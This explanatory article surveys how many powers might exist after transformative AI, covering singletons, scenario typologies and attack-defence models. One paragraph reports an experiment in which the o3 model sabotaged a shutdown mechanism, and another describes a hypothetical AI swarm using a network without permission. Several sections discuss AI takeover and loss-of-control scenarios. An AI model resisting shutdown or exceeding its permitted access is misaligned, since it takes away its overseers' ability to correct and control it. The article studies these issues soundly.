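# Several Powers After Transformative AI: How Many Could Last, and Whether They Would Fight, Trade or Cooperate at a Distance

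## What does it mean for power to be held by one actor or by several?

Scholars of international relations use the word polarity for the number of centres of power in the world. Since about 2000, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have applied the idea to a future in which AI does most of the work that human minds do now. They ask whether one actor would end up in charge of everything, or whether several would hold power and have to live with one another. These actors could be states, companies, AI systems with goals of their own and, much later, civilisations around other stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many of the terms used in this debate, first in informal remarks in 2002 and later in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The debate also draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

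Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and people tend to underestimate how large a change it implies. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. In his charts, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than any that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

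Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition is about ability rather than effect, so it would cover a system that never left a sealed laboratory and transformed nothing. It would not cover millions of merely competent systems doing the world's office and laboratory work, even though they might transform a great deal. Bostrom also did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A company is still an actor, which here means anything that pursues goals and controls resources as a unit.

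### One power without one ruler

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of power held by one actor include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself. Followers of such a code would favor one another. Once enough people had joined and could tell who had not, outsiders would do better by joining too, until the whole society acted toward common goals with nobody in charge. A treaty system could also count as one actor if its members could detect and stop any serious breach. The United Nations falls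 far short of this because any of five members can veto action by the Security Council, and all five have nuclear weapons.

Life under a singleton might look much like life without one. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that guarantees security but is otherwise nearly undetectable, while an enormous variety of people and groups pursue their own ends. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that all of them dislike.

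Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence for the last step from a few powers to one, and it has not been consistent. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also thought that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, but that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds harder.

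A unipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which one actor holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest. Political scientists often reserve "bipolar" for a world of two powers, according to the polarity entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. They also use "unipolar" loosely. Many applied it to the world after 1991, although the United States could not tax China or make Russia give up its missiles. Writers on AI usually mean something stricter. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a scenario unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. Their definition counts only AI systems, so it doesn't cover a group of states that keep full control of their machines.

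A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control if it chooses. Katja Grace (2014), summarizing the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 7*, distinguishes whether a project will gain such an advantage from whether it will use the advantage to form a singleton. For example, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, credits "quintessentially human considerations" for that restraint and suspects that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. But the United States had few bombs at first and only aircraft to carry them, so its advantage may never have been decisive in the strict sense, which weakens the example.

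Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than destroying them. For example, a state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its rivals without being able to govern them.

### Three periods

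Two people can disagree about whether the future holds one power or many simply because they have different dates in mind.

During the race to build transformative AI, the actors are today's states and companies. The important factors at this stage are the front-runner's lead, meaning how much sooner it develops capabilities than the next actor, and whether that lead is long enough for the front-runner to gain control.

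In the first decades after transformative AI arrives, the question is whether a balance of power can last. Laggards may catch up, one power may absorb the others, or all may agree to bind themselves. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton could build gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars.

Expansion into space would put great distances between actors. A message to the nearest star and its reply take more than eight years, and an exchange across the whole galaxy would take about two hundred thousand. Bostrom observed that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart for anything one did to affect another. Conversely, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies were within reach.

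The number of powers can rise or fall over time. Five closely matched developers might race each other, a treaty might bind their governments twenty years later, and colonists who left under the treaty might be beyond its enforcement thousands of years after that. An early monopoly can end, as the American nuclear monopoly did after four years, or it might never end. Bostrom allowed that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind-control technology could be stable forever.

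### Where one actor ends and another begins

The same people and machines can count as one actor or many, depending on whether they work together. A country might have three AI companies, one of which runs ten thousand copies of its best model. If the government requisitioned all three companies in wartime, a foreign general would be right to plan against one opponent. In peacetime, when the companies sue the government and undercut one another, there are four actors. If the ten thousand copies turned out to share a goal that nobody intended, and worked for it together, they would be a fifth. If each copy instead pursued its own goal, the total would be 10,004.

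Legal scholars face this puzzle when assigning liability. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and calls in models from other companies. The swarm uses a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can trace which agent approved it. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

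They draw the boundary around shared goals, and argue for this with an example of twins. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. Only a penalty that falls on both will deter them, so the law must treat them as one agent. A government trying to deter or bargain with an AI-run rival has the same problem, because a threat works only if it affects whatever has the goals.

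By this test, identical copies can still be separate actors. Some goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. Similarly, ten thousand copies that each want to be the one who helps their own user may compete for the same computing power. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which addresses the separate question of which AI systems might deserve moral consideration, also allows that two systems can have the same functional self and remain two subjects. Ownership can divide copies too. Grace noted that the instances of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society controlled them.

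Copies might still work together. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that, among software copies of human brains (emulations), evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson lays out the reasoning that coordination can bring huge gains, that shared values make coordination easier, and that shared values take little effort to build in, especially in emulations.

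There is little evidence from existing systems. In experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but the models were also told that they would never run again, and a more dramatic prompt could change behaviour for other reasons.

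A group can be one actor even if its members don't share goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts that lawyers have long treated the corporation as an agent in its own right. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a general test, under which a group is one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Their main example is a common machine-learning design with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ratings, but together they behave like a single agent pursuing the reward.

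The test needs a safeguard, because even a stone passes as an agent if we credit it with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. That description is useless for prediction because it fits whatever the stone does. Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent, which implies that being one actor is a matter of degree. A close alliance, for example, might count as one actor for most purposes but as several for others.

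### Why the count matters

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of how separate actors can fail where a single one would succeed. Two powers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a weapons programme or race. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response. The only one in this table is for both powers to race. Mutual restraint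 is not an equilibrium because either power could gain 2 by switching to racing.

Suppose the two powers share one goal, so that each cares about the total. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 to both, a one-sided race 5 and a mutual race 2. Each power does better by holding back, whether the other holds back (6 against 5) or races (5 against 2), so the dilemma disappears even though the weapons are the same. Enforcement can also remove the dilemma without changing either power's goals. If an authority fines a racer 3 points, racing yields 2 instead of 5 when the other holds back, and minus 2 instead of 1 when the other races, so each power holds back for selfish reasons. Arms races come first on Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton could solve, and it might solve them through either a shared goal or enforcement. Independent powers can also avoid a mutual race, because real rivals usually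 meet more than once and the prospect of later retaliation can make restraint the better choice.

Whether several powers can survive also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defence. If 20 units of attack defeat 100 units of defence, even a small rival is dangerous. If it takes 300 units, weaker powers can hold out.

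The balance between attacker and defender can shift as both put in more effort. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the two sides searching the same software for flaws, where an attack works if it uses a flaw that the defender has not repaired. Say there are ten flaws, each side finds them at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If each side finds one, the attacker gets in nine times out of ten. The odds are the same if each finds nine, because the attacker's nine usually include the one the defender missed. The attack is certain to fail only when the defender has repaired all ten.

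### The leading actors in late 2026

The leading actors in late 2026 are two states, the United States and China, and a small number of companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar but also treats the leading developers as geopolitical actors, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest sources of innovation. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all of the 350 experts the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed about AI and the global order agreed that AI labs are already gaining power relative to the public sector (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). The American government and American companies do not always act together. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance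 and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. China is closer to a single actor. In Segal's account, the Communist Party is in command and directs private effort toward government goals, although the interests of firms and the state do not always overlap. The European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on the United States and China by gaining an advantage in chips, energy, data centres or talent.

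## What kinds of world have people described?

Researchers have sorted the possible futures in many ways, depending on their purpose. Bostrom wanted to know which problems would matter in the very long run, while several think tanks wanted to help officials plan for the next few years. As a result, a future that has its own category in one scheme may be missing from another.

### From a single AI to an ecology

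In 2014, Bostrom divided outcomes into singleton and multipolar, according to whether there is one decision-maker at the top or several. With a singleton, nearly everything depends on its goals. When several powers remain, the result also depends on how they compete and bargain, so it could be bad even if every power has decent goals.

The word "multipolar" covers very different worlds. Three rival AI systems would have to plan for one another's moves, as nuclear powers do, so game theory is the natural way to study them. Among a billion small AI agents, no single agent's choice would matter much to the rest. The better tools there are economics, for predicting prices and wages, and evolutionary theory, for predicting what sort of agent will multiply. Although there is no sharp line between a few agents and very many, conclusions about a few may not apply to a billion. For example, a few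 rivals might be expected to deter one another, but this may not carry over to a billion agents because there may be no particular agent to deter.

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished scenarios by what kind of thing advanced AI would be. In his "superintelligence perspective", it is one agent, or a few, with abilities far beyond those of people. Dafoe found this picture most useful for scenarios with a very fast take-off, such as an intelligence explosion. In his "AI ecology perspective", the world contains a diverse population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. One of his examples is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people from the economy without superintelligence taking over at any single moment. Another is Eric Drexler's proposal that AI will arrive as many narrow services,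 each superhuman at its own task.

Dafoe's remaining picture treats AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Today's states and companies stay in place, but AI changes the wages, weapons and surveillance that their relations depend on. Dafoe thought this picture was the closest to what most economists and policy analysts believe.

He wanted to decide where research effort should go. Someone who fears a single superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who expects AI to resemble the combustion engine has a harder job, because no one person or company caused urban sprawl, strategic bombing or climate change. All three pictures could be right, perhaps at different times. For example, ordinary AI might first upset the nuclear balance between two states, and one of them might then build a superintelligence during the crisis.

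### Futures drawn up for governments

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The futures differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from AGI.

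| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The RAND team drafted these futures from existing literature and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose futures for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and warn that none is a prediction.

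Each future rests on different assumptions. In the coalition future, neither attack nor defence has the advantage, so AI can spread among the United States and its allies without upsetting the military balance. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. The American government therefore takes direct control of development, and foreign rivals end up more than a year behind. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, so companies, criminals and political radicals all get it and states struggle to cope. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which the United States and China both sign and secretly break.

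The row for close races combines worlds as different as Cold War 2, which has two main powers, and The Wild Frontier, which has a great many. The columns also measure gains and losses from Washington's point of view. Pavel and colleagues give no separate column to a future in which the United States and China rise together and leave everyone else behind. They fold it into the first two columns, though it could be the future that matters most to people in Brazil or Nigeria.

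Companies play a larger part in the five scenarios that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. Each has two endings, depending on how one event turns out. In The Plateau, a shortage of good training data slows progress, and small, cheap models spread. The leading company then gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, investment collapses, but useful AI tools remain widely available. If it succeeds, a competitor matches the new system within four months and publishes its own model. Outsiders then strip out the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

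In another scenario, called Big AI, a few American companies control the most capable systems. In one of its endings, Silicon Blackmail, even governments cannot challenge these companies. The other scenarios cover rivalry between states and a rapid take-off driven by AI that improves itself.

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) describe eight numbered worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the US government. Each world is a different combination of answers to three questions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the most advanced systems.

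| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 1. Something between an arms race and a space race | 2. The United States stands alone |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 3. All-out proliferation | 4. A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | 5. A grinding innovation race | 6. A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | 7. A race to spread systems abroad | 8. An ordinary technology contest, as with 5G |

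Sullivan and Feldman designed the grid to test policies. A secret national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might make sense in World One. In World Three it would add little security, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Sullivan and Feldman suspect that many people who argue about AI policy disagree about which world they are in. That seems right for export controls on chips, since the case for them depends heavily on how easily rivals can copy advances. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage describes a world in which China stands alone at the top. The grid has no such world, and Sullivan and Feldman consider China arriving first only as a possibility within World One.

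Unlike these three schemes, *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, has an axis for whether people can control the AI. Its categories come from a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered how AI might develop by 2030. The scenarios vary by the pace of progress, how reliably people can control the systems, the number of leading developers and the gap between them. If there is one controllable superintelligence, the result is "Hyperpower", where the main danger is global tyranny. If there are two or more, the result is "Hypercompetition", where the main danger is a war that AI starts or speeds up. If people cannot control the systems, the result is "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), however many there are.

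### Beliefs about AI, and ways of turning it into power

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' beliefs, rather than possible worlds, into three groups. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. AI takes over AI research, so a small lead keeps growing, and the leader uses it to build weapons that can easily disarm everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine mostly agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect humanity to lose control of it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human jobs, but sovereign states, labour and capital survive in recognisable form.

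These doctrines differ on two questions. People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction disagree about whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. Both groups disagree with people who expect replacement about how much AI will change the world. The boundaries between the doctrines are loose, and Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between them.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes the step from having powerful AI to having power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

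- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from all of this

A state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that the technology could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that states will sometimes fail to do so. Loss of control could leave the first state to build AGI weaker than before. The framework also has four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it alone, and both have it. CNAS adds that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

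### The typologies side by side

| Typology | Number of actors | Type of actor | How they interact | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One, or two or more | Anything that decides as a unit | Left open when there are several | Unlimited, including space |
| Few or countless AIs | A handful up to billions | AI systems | Strategic rivalry, or markets and natural selection | After AGI, with no end date |
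| Dafoe | One or a few, a large ecology, or today's institutions | AI agents and services, companies, states | Races, markets, changed forms of ordinary politics | Coming decades and beyond |
| Pavel and colleagues | One leader, or several in a close race | Mostly states, with companies and others in some futures | Alliance, cold war, disorder, evaded treaty, war | Around and after the arrival of AGI, undated |
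| Özcan and colleagues | One dominant developer up to many | Companies and states | Commercial competition, state rivalry, cyberattacks | A few years from mid-2025 |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Two main powers, with others following | States | Racing, copying, restraint, competition for foreign users | Undated, up to and just after superintelligence |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | One, or two or more | States, companies, uncontrolled AI | War, tyranny, AI takeover | To about 2030 |
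| Amadori and colleagues | One winner, AI in place of humanity, or today's many | States and AI systems | Threats and disarming strikes, takeover, ordinary trade | The next few years for dominance and extinction |
| CNAS | Two | States | Rivalry with some need to coordinate | Coming years and decades |

The shorter a scheme's time horizon, the more its actors resemble today's states and companies. This is reasonable for an official planning the next budget, but it makes the schemes written for governments of little use for understanding a world in which most bargaining is between AI systems.

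### Two nuclear powers, four months apart

Suppose the United States builds a superintelligence in March and China builds one in July. Both have nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack made with today's technology.

A believer in the dominance doctrine would think the four-month gap could be decisive. If the American system speeds up AI research, the gap may widen and give the United States time to disable China's arsenal before July. The doctrine draws attention to whether missile defences or cyberattacks could prevent nuclear retaliation. It is much less useful for working out how the two states would live together if retaliation remained possible.

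Cold War 2 is the closest match in RAND's grid. RAND counts it as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Its storyline highlights Taiwan, the South China Sea and accidental clashes between autonomous weapons. But Cold War 2 assumes that the two countries' systems are roughly equal, while The New '90s assumes a gap of more than a year. A four-month lead falls between them, and the grid doesn't indicate which future it would lead to.

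The same events could belong to Sullivan and Feldman's World One or World Three, depending on why the gap was so short, so an official who knew only the dates could not choose the right policy. If China stole or imitated the American model, copying is easy. Chip controls might then only delay rivals, and Washington should concentrate on protecting its infrastructure against attacks from many directions. If China developed its model independently by racing at full speed, copying could still be hard, and the gap was short because the two countries progressed at almost the same pace. Washington should then tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them.

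Cass-Beggs and da Mota would call this Hypercompetition as long as each government controlled its own system, and Rogue ASI if either lost control. The two dates are therefore not enough to classify the scenario under their scheme. But Hypercompetition covers any number of superintelligences above one, so a gap of four days and a gap of four months fall into the same category, even though the distance between developers is one of the scheme's underlying variables.

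None of these schemes has an axis for nuclear weapons, although they could determine whether the United States could use its lead. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads, enough to destroy many cities, so the leader might not dare to attack even if it were far ahead in every other respect.

### Missing odds and missing steps

Most of these authors give no probabilities. Sullivan and Feldman urge officials to decide which of the eight worlds is most likely and to update the odds of each as evidence comes in, but they give no starting odds. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the five scenarios, makes no forecast beyond judging that futures without major disruption are unlikely.

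Assigning probabilities to the worlds in a grid is hard because the answers to its questions affect one another. Suppose an official gives even odds to the two possible answers to each of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. If the answers were independent, each world would have a probability of 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But Sullivan and Feldman expect China's choice to depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress. Suppose China would race with 90 per cent probability if superintelligence were within reach, and with 10 per cent probability if it were not. The probability of World One then rises to 22.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9), and that of World Two, in which America stands alone, falls to 2.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1), even though the overall chance that China races is still one half.

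Amadori and colleagues do reproduce some probabilities, from a list on Wikipedia of experts' estimates that AI will cause human extinction:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: above 95 per cent
- Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher: 80 per cent in 2023, up from 20 per cent in 2021
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher: 50 per cent
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer: 50 per cent
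- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: 10 to 25 per cent
- Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner: 0 per cent

These estimates are personal judgements, not outputs of a shared model, and they don't all measure the same thing, since Amodei's includes deliberate misuse. They also don't specify how many powers there would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% might expect it to come from one rogue AI, a war between two governments' AI systems, or slow displacement by millions of AI agents.

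Few of the schemes explain how one world would turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman explain some of these changes. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost immediately, turning World Two into World One. World Four is temporary by definition, because others can copy the American system as soon as they decide to. The storylines of Özcan and colleagues are more detailed, tracing events year by year to a fork. Narratives such as *AI 2027*, in which American and Chinese AI systems eventually make a deal, include still more of the steps, but each follows only one or two of a vast number of possible paths.

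The schemes written for governments also stop well before anyone settles other star systems, and some of their axes would be hard to apply there. Export controls and stolen models, for example, matter when a rival can catch up in months. News of a breakthrough on Earth would take years to reach even the nearest star, and Earth might have made several more breakthroughs by then.

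## Will one actor get far enough ahead to rule alone?

One actor could rule alone by attacking its rivals before they can protect themselves, or by growing until their combined resources no longer matter. An attack might need a lead of only a few weeks if it is quick and defences are slow. Outgrowing everyone else would take longer, but it might not break any law or treaty.

### Attacking before rivals can defend

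Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to estimate whether the first powerful AI system would end up as the only one. They had in mind systems that seek power and act on their own, so the model fits states and companies only loosely. Takeoff, as they use the word, begins when a system comes into existence. It ends when the system is free to pursue its goals and able to carry out an attack or a defence. The model has four quantities, each a length of time:

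- takeoff time, which is the same for every system
- lag time, the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of its rival's
- attack time, which the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which the rival needs after its own takeoff to put up a defence

The leader can strike once takeoff time plus attack time has passed. The rival is safe once lag time, takeoff time and defence time have all passed. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the leader wins if

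attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days and a defence takes 3 days to build. If the rival is 60 days behind the leader and an attack takes 6 days to prepare, the leader strikes on day 106, and the rival's defence would not have been ready until day 163. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the leader strikes on day 130, but the rival has had a working defence since day 118.

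Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve and calculate the chance that the leader wins. The leader's margin is the lag plus the defence time, minus the attack time. With the 60-day lag, the average margin is 57 days. The standard deviation is 3 days for the lag and 1 day for each of the other two times, so the margin's standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The average is about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader is almost certain to win. With the 15-day lag, the average margin is minus 12 days and its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, which gives the leader a chance of about 0.003.

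That tiny probability depends heavily on how narrow the curves are. If the standard deviation of the 15-day lag were 15 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise to about 0.22. Nobody can forecast the gap between two AI projects to within a few days, so both results work better as illustrations than as estimates.

The model can also give a minimum probability that the leader wins, without exact times. The leader is certain to win if a defence takes longer than an attack, or if the lag is longer than an attack. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might be 92 per cent confident that at least one of these conditions holds. The leader's chance of winning is then at least 92 per cent, because it might also win if neither holds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely.

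### Whether the leader would dare to attack

An actor that could win might still hold back if it is unsure of winning or afraid of what would follow a failure. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the threat of retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to minus 200, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, it will attack even with a very small chance of success.

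The leader may not know that it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this favours defence, because an actor that might be behind is less likely to succeed in an attack and more likely to suffer one. For example, an actor might be equally likely to be 15 days ahead or 15 days behind, when an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If it is behind and prepares an attack, its rival strikes 15 days before that attack is ready, while the actor has no defence. If it prepares a defence instead, the defence is ready 12 days before the rival strikes.

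Uncertainty about who leads protects rivals much less when the possible lead is long compared with the time an attack takes. If one actor is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, that actor's defence would be ready 57 days too late to stop an attack by the leader. An actor that doesn't know whether it is ahead might as well prepare an attack, unless a failed attack would bring severe retaliation.

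Having more rivals also favours defence. To rule alone, the leader must defeat every one of them, and each has its own lag and defence time. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance against each rival and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 59 per cent with five rivals and 35 per cent with ten. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks, while each rival has more potential attackers and so more reason to defend itself. But the results might not be independent. If all ten rivals ran the same software, one undiscovered flaw could be enough to defeat them all. This is one reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several powers would be safer for humanity than one, see some value in AI systems that differ from one another.

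### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

Takeoff time cancels, which is surprising because many people think speed decides whether one actor can get far ahead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of a project that needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and has a six-month lead over the next project. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which most of the improvement comes from the AI itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then has strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. If the same progress took ten years, a six-month lead would leave the two projects at nearly the same level throughout.

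If AI capability doubles every month, a developer with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable, and if every two years, only about 1.2 times. A short lead can therefore be decisive only if capability doubles several times during it, and there are practical reasons to doubt that it will. If training each new model takes three to six months, a six-month lead leaves time for only one or two rounds of improvement, however quickly the AI comes up with ideas. Each improvement might also be harder than the last, which would give rivals time to narrow the gap.

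Takeoff time cancels out in the Lag-Attack-Defense model because of two simplifying assumptions. The first is that an attack always succeeds before the rival's defence is ready and always fails afterwards, however capable the attacker is. But an attacker 64 times as capable as its victim might break through a finished defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff matters again if the chance of success depends on relative capability. The second assumption is that takeoff lasts equally long for everyone. If the leader's takes 50 days and its rival's takes 100, the extra 50 days have the same effect as a longer lag. The cancellation is therefore not a reason to dismiss Bostrom's concern.

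### How the balance changes with scale

Whether attack or defence has the advantage may depend on how much both sides spend. Analysts often describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both budgets grow. They used contest functions, formulas that turn each side's effort into an expected result.

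In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a border. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many troops as it usefully can into a few points. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for 1 unit of attackers, and each unit of defenders destroys 2 units of attackers. The table shows the results when the two sides have equal forces.

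| Total force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit gaps in the defender's line, but eventually the defender has enough troops to close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied deception forced the German army to spread itself over many possible landing sites. They suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site they thought plausible.

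The earlier example of a system with ten software flaws follows the same pattern. The attacker's advantage peaks when each side finds five flaws, leaving an average of 2.5 that only the attacker knows. AI tools that find flaws cheaply have the same effect as more spending by both sides. They might help attackers for a while, then help defenders once defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders would also gain if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

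This should only partly reassure a leader's rivals. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence, which could determine whether a leader can disarm a nuclear power. Their comparison also assumes that both sides grow together. If an attacker pulls ahead and finds all ten flaws while the defender finds only five, the attacker still has five ways in.

### Growing larger than everyone else

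A larger economy doesn't necessarily increase its relative lead over a smaller one. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, whether 3 or 30 per cent a year, American output will still be eight times as large in a century, though the gap in dollars will have widened.

The ratio changes if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AI could have this effect. At present a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Once AI and robots can do most jobs, it can spend its output on more AI and robots, which will produce still more output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

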